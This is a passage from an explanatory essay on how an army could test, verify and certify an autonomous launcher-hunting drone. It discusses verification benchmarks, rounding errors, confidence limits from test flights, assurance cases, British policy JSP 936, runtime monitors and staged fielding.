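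A second benchmark concerns the stability of a small four-rotor drone. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a simple neural network trained to approximate them in two dimensions, because the original equations are harder to verify. The winner proved 68 of the 80 claims and refuted 12. To apply the proofs to a real drone, engineers would also need a limit on how far the approximation can differ from actual flight, including flight in gusts or with damaged rotors. They would usually estimate that limit from test flights.

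### Differences between the proof and the running code

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. On the drone, rounding could raise a truck's score from just below 0.80 in the proof to just above it in flight.

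The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran was a rounding error of this kind. A proof that treated a tenth of a second as exact could have shown that the radar stayed on target however long the system ran. An attempt to prove the same claim with the 24-bit clock included and no limit on running time would have failed, exposing the fault.

Verifiers also use rounded arithmetic because it is much faster. Katz and colleagues had their solver measure the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and correct it if it grew too large, but they acknowledge this doesn't guarantee a sound result. Rounding has also made the competition hard to judge. The earlier rules allowed small numerical errors, so one program could prove a claim while another produced a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues say results in borderline cases may still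 depend on how a computer runs the network.

Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a stronger claim than they need, for example that the truck's score stays below 0.79, and then proving that rounding always adds less than 0.01. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say its results already account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. The organisers marked at least one answer incorrect for 8 of the 13 programs, including one answer from the winner. The incorrect answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. One program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose verifiers that report false proofs. On another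 benchmark, the organisers marked 7 of ACT's 72 answers incorrect.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. Users of any of these programs must still trust a large piece of unverified software. The organisers hope eventually to require a written proof for each claim, which a much simpler program could check.

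### Which failures a proof removes

The proof of the drone's fence does not depend on what vehicles are on the ground. If a relief agency brings crane trucks into a village outside the search area and the proof's assumptions hold, the drone will not attack them there, even though nobody listed cranes as a condition.

A proof can also remain valid after a software update. Under Littlewood's rule, retraining the camera network each month would reset the count of failure-free flights, but the proof about the fence would still hold if the fence were properly isolated from the network. Developers would have to repeat any proofs about the network itself, which takes computing time rather than flights. At the competition's time limits, all 186 ACAS Xu checks fit within six hours.

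Inside the search area, the drone still depends on its camera software. Suppose that without a fence it would attack something outside the area on 1 flight in 1,000 and a wrong target inside the area on 1 flight in 100, or about 11 wrong attacks in 1,000 flights. With a fence whose assumptions fail on 1 flight in 10,000, the total falls only to about 10.1. The fence may still prevent most of the civilian deaths if nearly all the civilians live outside the area. But the proof doesn't limit wrong attacks inside the area, so the army would still need test flights in conditions like those of the war to bound their rate.

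## What a commander can be told

Suppose the army makes those test flights before it sends the drone to the front. It flies the drone 60 times over a range laid out like the farmland where the launchers hide, with trucks and decoys placed among the launchers, and jams it on 6 of the flights. The drone never attacks anything except a launcher. A commander whose search area is near a village then asks how far to trust it.

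### A statement a tester could sign

If a weapon completes 60 test flights without attacking a wrong target, the success-run formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% per flight on its rate of wrong-target attacks, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to a mix in which 1 flight in 10 meets jamming. The 6 jammed flights alone support a limit of only 39% for flights under jamming. If the enemy jams 9 flights in 10, the limit from all 60 test flights is about 35%, because 54 of them provide no evidence about jamming. Testers cannot calculate a limit for conditions that nobody listed.

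A tester could sign this:

> Between 2 and 20 March the drone, running software version 4.2, made 60 daylight flights over open farmland, among the vehicles and decoys listed in the annex. It attacked only launchers. If operational flights meet the same conditions in the same proportions, we can say with 95% confidence that the drone will attack a wrong target on at most 4.9% of them. Six of the test flights faced jamming, all from one type of jammer, so the limit for flights against that jammer is 39%. We have no figure for other jammers, for conditions missing from the annex or for later software.

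Commanders plan operations that involve many flights, so the tester might also convert the rate per flight into a risk for the whole operation. If the rate is 4.9% per flight, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 20 flights is 63%, though the true rate may be far lower.

The test does not support any part of the shorter statement that the commander's staff may want: "We are 95% sure that the drone will hit only launchers tomorrow, jammed or not, anywhere along the front, and it makes fewer mistakes than a crew."

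| Words in the stronger statement | Unsupported step |
|---|---|
| "95% sure … tomorrow" | The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a true limit. A probability for tomorrow also needs a prior belief about the drone |
| "will hit only launchers" | The results are consistent with a wrong attack on 1 flight in 21, and the count leaves out launchers that the drone missed |
| "jammed or not" | Only six flights met jamming, all from the same type of jammer |
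| "anywhere along the front" | Every flight was over open farmland in daylight, against decoys that the testers chose |
| "fewer mistakes than a crew" | No crew flew the same missions |

The army can fill some of these gaps. Another 53 jammed flights without a failure would bring the upper limit on the failure rate with that jammer down to 5%, and crews could fly the same 60 missions for comparison.

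### How people use the figure

Even a careful statement can fail if the commander misreads it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated much more on the machine's performance than on how operators work with it. Similarly, participants in a University of Maryland workshop for specialists in operational testing thought that neglect of the human operator was the greatest challenge in developing military AI and autonomy, according to ARLIS's workshop report, *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024). These are expert opinions rather than measurements of how commanders interpret a confidence level.

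A commander who trusts the drone too much may send it over a market town, and one who trusts it too little may instead send a crew within range of the launchers. A test team could look for both mistakes by giving officers the signed statement and a list of ten possible missions, some outside the tested conditions, and asking which they would approve. If many officers made either mistake, the team would need to rewrite the statement or change the training.

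### Assurance cases

Besides the 60 flights, the army's evidence may include a proof about the fence, millions of simulated flights and a catalogue of scenario tests. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy explains why no single method is sufficient. Methods that can examine a great many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, which make them less accurate. The most accurate methods, such as operational tests, are too slow and expensive to examine many situations. The guidebook therefore recommends testing single components first, then groups of them and finally the whole system, and combining the results into one argument.

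That argument is called an assurance case. It is structured and uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, it consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The team starts with a claim too broad to test directly, such as "the drone is acceptable for attacking launchers in this area by day", and divides it into smaller claims until it has evidence for each one.

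| Part of the claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead stays disarmed outside the search area | A proof, and navigation errors measured in flight | The enemy may transmit false satellite signals |
| The drone attacks a wrong target inside the area on at most 1 flight in 20 | 60 clean flights | The range had less farm traffic than the real area |
| The drone breaks off if its camera fails | 30 flights on which engineers switched the camera off | A cracked lens may not look like a failure to the software |
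| Crews enter the right search area | Trials with ordinary crews | No crew in the trials had been awake all night |

Bloomfield and colleagues call such reasons for doubt "defeaters". Some are direct evidence against a claim, such as footage of the drone diving on a truck. Others, like those in the table, only weaken the support for it. The team has to answer each defeater or accept the doubt that remains. It can look for more defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.

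The method also requires a "side claim" to justify each division. Here, it is that these four parts cover every important way the drone could do harm. A novel condition could make this claim false even though all four parts still appear well supported. Bloomfield and colleagues note that outlines of assurance cases often omit side claims for brevity, although a real case would have to spell them out. A commander who sees only the outline may therefore not see the claim that is most in doubt.

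There is also no agreed way to calculate how much confidence the whole case deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four parts. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be 81% sure that all four are true. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the figure could be from 80% to 95%. With 20 such parts, it is 36% if the doubts are independent and zero in the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as a research topic. In practice, assessors often decide that the remaining doubts no longer matter and call their confidence "adequate", a term about as precise as "sufficient confidence" in Directive 3000.09.

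Two assessors may therefore disagree about the same case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), based on discussions with people involved in certifying machinery, reports that the lack of objective criteria for accepting a case is a problem. Suppliers may also want to hide the details of their argument to protect trade secrets. If the maker of the drone's camera software did this, the army would have to take on trust the part of the case that matters most to people in the search area.

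An assurance case is still better than unconnected test reports, because it shows which conclusions depend on which evidence. When a new jammer appears, the team can find every claim that relied on tests against the old one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) continues the process through fielding and operations, so that the case changes with the system. It also presents assurance as a way to field AI faster, since uncertainty about testing and requirements has delayed adoption.

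### Certifying one task at a time

An army can approve a weapon for one task at a time. The guidebook recommends this approach, called task-based certification, which resembles how people earn qualifications in stages. The drone might first be certified to attack launchers on open farmland by day. Woodland, dusk and heavy jamming would each need further tests, and evaluators would withhold certificates for tasks where the evidence was too weak. The army would get a useful weapon before evaluators knew how it behaves in other conditions.

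The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time to prepare and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective. Dividing flights among tasks also raises the upper limit on each task's failure rate. If a team divides 60 clean flights equally among four tasks, each task has 15 flights and a limit of 18%. Pooling the results would bring the limit back to 4.9%, but it would apply only to an equal mix of the four tasks.

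Soldiers also find new uses for their weapons. Designers intended the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for stationary targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. According to the guidebook, soldiers will probably find new uses for autonomous systems too, but without an operator in continuous control to work out the technique. Testers would have to show that the new use works. If they take too long, crews may use the drone in ways its certificate doesn't cover, or leave it on the ground when it would have helped.

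### British policy on dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies similar ideas across the UK's armed forces. A later Ministry of Defence report describes it as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. JSP 936 states that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside the operating context it was designed for, and that errors are possible even within that context.

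JSP 936 requires project teams to define the context in which a system will operate and communicate it to operators and to the people who own the risk. Teams must also constrain the system's behaviour, and the policy suggests limits on place, time or function. During use, they must monitor the system's performance and surroundings to check that it is still operating in the approved conditions. If a team buys a civilian system, it must identify how military conditions differ from those the system was designed for.

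The policy requires teams to demonstrate performance with confidence that matches the risk from failure, but it gives no figures. To show that a failure occurs in no more than 5% of flights, a team might accept 50% confidence if the failure is a drone crashing in a field, which takes 14 flights without a failure, and demand 99% if it is an attack on the wrong target, which takes 90.

JSP 936 is stricter than most testing policies about inputs outside the intended design. It requires teams to show that the system behaves safely when it receives such inputs, but acknowledges that identifying them all is not feasible. A team can therefore show that the drone breaks off when it meets fog, a blocked lens or a known trick, but not that it would do so in every novel condition.

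The policy is in many ways an "aiming point", according to its cover note, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring safety risks that are difficult to quantify in a safety case. The regulator also says it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the wider system's design.

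### Limits on area, time and target

One form of protection is to keep the drone away from the people it might harm. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle on a given flight is

P(attack on a civilian vehicle) = P(one is in the area) × P(the drone attacks, if one is there)

Tests of the software address only the second factor. The army can estimate the first by watching the area. Suppose unarmed drones check it on 299 separate occasions during the nightly curfew and never see a civilian vehicle. The chance that one is there is then at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The chance of an attack on one is therefore also at most 1%, even if the armed drone would attack every civilian vehicle it saw.

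This limit covers the crane trucks because it does not depend on how the software scores them. But it holds only while civilians keep the same habits, and it does not cover people on foot or indoors. If traffic varies by day of the week, ten looks in one night provide little more information than one. The drone must also work at night, and the daylight tests did not show that it can.

Limits on time and target type also reduce exposure. A drone that searches for ten minutes passes fewer vehicles than one that searches for two hours, and its information about the area has less time to go out of date. If the software may attack only one large type of launcher, testers have fewer lookalikes to consider. UK Ministry of Defence safety guidance (2026) addresses the proposed operating envelope in the safety case from the concept and design stages, when designers can still build in such limits.

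All these limits make the weapon less useful. A launcher at the centre of a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres can leave it in three minutes at 40 kilometres an hour. An enemy who works out when and where the drones operate can move at other times. If the drone attacks only one type of launcher, the enemy can mount its rockets on something else.

Limits reduce the drone's usefulness most when jamming cuts the radio link, which is also when an army most wants autonomy. A commander who can contact the drone can cancel the attack if a bus turns into the area, or extend the search if the launcher drives away. Without a link, the commander must decide everything before launch, so the limits have to be tighter.

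### A monitor that stops the mission

The army can also add an onboard monitor, separate from the software that chooses targets, that can stop a mission. The guidebook calls this runtime assurance and describes the monitor as a predictable "wrapper" around less predictable software. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the work among three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the drone, these might check that the light is good enough, the camera is working and the flight path stays within the search area.

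Suppose the drone would attack a wrong target on 4% of flights without a monitor. If the monitor stops 90% of those attacks and 10% of the correct ones, the rate of wrong attacks falls to 0.4% and the army loses a tenth of its successful missions. Many commanders would accept that. But testers can measure the monitor's 90% success rate only on faults they know how to create. The monitor may catch far fewer mistakes in a novel condition, especially if the image looks ordinary and the software's confidence score is high.

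A monitor uses computing power and must itself be tested. According to the guidebook, defining the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and checking it in real time is also a significant challenge. If the boundary is too tight, the enemy can use it as a defence. For example, if the monitor stops every mission on which jamming is stronger than in the tests, a powerful enough jammer would protect every launcher in range. If the monitor ignores jamming, the commander must again rely on six flights.

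Without a link, the drone can't refer a doubtful case to its crew, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do. JSP 936 mentions two options, "fail safe" and "fail operational". A drone that fails safe might disarm and land, perhaps where the enemy can recover it and study its software. One that fails operational would carry on with whatever sensors still work. Stopping can be the more dangerous choice. If a ship's missile defence shuts down because an incoming object looks unfamiliar, the crew may die.

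### Staged fielding

The army can first fly the drones unarmed at the front. Their software runs as usual and records every vehicle it would have attacked, and analysts then check the images. If 299 such flights produce no wrong choices, the upper limit on the error rate per flight falls to 1% for the real mix of traffic, weather and jamming.

Unarmed flights measure performance before the enemy adapts, because an enemy who hasn't yet lost a launcher to the drone has little reason to develop a disguise against it. The flights also depend on analysts recognising every vehicle, and a good decoy may fool both the analysts and the software.

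The next stage might be armed flights over areas with few civilians, stopping after the first wrong attack the army discovers. How much harm this prevents depends on how many strikes the army can check. If it can check half of them, there will be two wrong attacks on average by the time it discovers one, and if it can check only a tenth, there will be ten. Jamming makes checking harder by blocking the video, so a second drone may have to watch from a distance and bring its recording home. That leaves fewer aircraft to search for launchers.

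The army should decide beforehand which results would allow the next stage. Otherwise, an impatient headquarters may expand the drone's use after one promising month. A software update also interrupts the sequence of stages, because the new version has no record of its own. The army could repeat the unarmed flights after each update, which would mean using the older version for a few more days.

### Whether to field on limited evidence

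The pressure to field early comes partly from the speed of software development. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes drone contracts that took as little as 110 days from concept to award, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months. It argues that rapid change is necessary to win future wars, but that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can assess it. It also cites a Defense Science Board study that found the gap was widening.

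Schmidt and colleagues want more automated testing, better simulators and continued independent oversight, rather than less testing. They also suggest that sound results from developmental tests could count towards operational ones. In their own example, the F-35's simulator eventually let testers evaluate combat that they could not stage safely or affordably on a range, but making it credible enough for decisions about combat readiness proved difficult. An army that relied on simulation to save time would first need time to make its simulator credible. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office also make independent oversight harder.

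Those who favour early fielding point out that soldiers die while testers gather evidence. The strength of this argument depends on what more testing would achieve. If another month allowed 60 more clean flights, the limit would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. A commander who would use the drone at either figure gains little from the lower number. But a fault that affects 3% of flights has an 84% chance of appearing at least once in 60 flights, and engineers could then repair it before the drone killed someone. Delay makes most sense when more testing is likely to change the design or the decision.

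Supporters also argue that armies can tolerate failure in cheap machines without crews. *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's report for the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends that test safety rules account for the different risk that uncrewed systems pose to human life. This is a weaker reason to accept errors in war than in testing, because removing the crew does not protect people on the ground.

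The argument works much better for missed targets than for wrong ones. Suppose each drone has a 50% chance of destroying a launcher and a 5% chance of attacking something else. If their failures are independent, sending four drones instead of one raises the chance of destroying the launcher to 94%, and the chance of at least one wrong attack to 19%. But a paper from IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that machines with the same design and training may fail together, so all four drones might miss the launcher or attack the same bus.

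Human crews have not passed such tests either, and supporters of autonomous weapons reasonably object to holding machines to a higher standard. JSP 936 accepts the argument that an AI system is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. A modest trial can be enough to show this if the difference is large. If crews made wrong attacks on 6 of 60 missions and the drone made none on 60 similar ones, chance would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. But the comparison applies only to the conditions in the trial. The IDA paper notes that people avoid some failures through training and common sense, and that testers of a machine must check for these failures explicitly. For example, a pilot who had never seen a crane truck might still realise that it was clearing rubble.

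Others hold that some uses should be barred when nobody can put an upper bound on the risk. Civilians have not agreed to bear that risk, and they gain little if the weapon works. The harm may also extend far beyond one strike. An autonomous weapon that sinks a neutral state's warship could start a war, so showing that the chance of this is at most 1% per mission would not be enough, and no one can rehearse an international crisis often enough to demonstrate a much lower bound.

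JSP 936 gives both sides some support. It forbids using AI where difficulties with assurance create too much risk. Yet its cover note considers it much more likely that a given concept could eventually be safe and responsible than that it never could. Supporters can add that an unmeasured risk isn't necessarily a large one. A commander who refuses the drone may instead fire unguided rockets into the same area, which could kill more civilians.

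That comparison depends on what the commander would otherwise do, and on whether limits can keep the consequences of an unexpected failure small. Over empty farmland during a curfew, the army can observe how rarely civilians are present, and limited tests of the drone may be enough. In a crowded port or near a neutral fleet, the outcome depends almost entirely on which target the drone chooses, and 60 clean flights provide far too little evidence about that choice.
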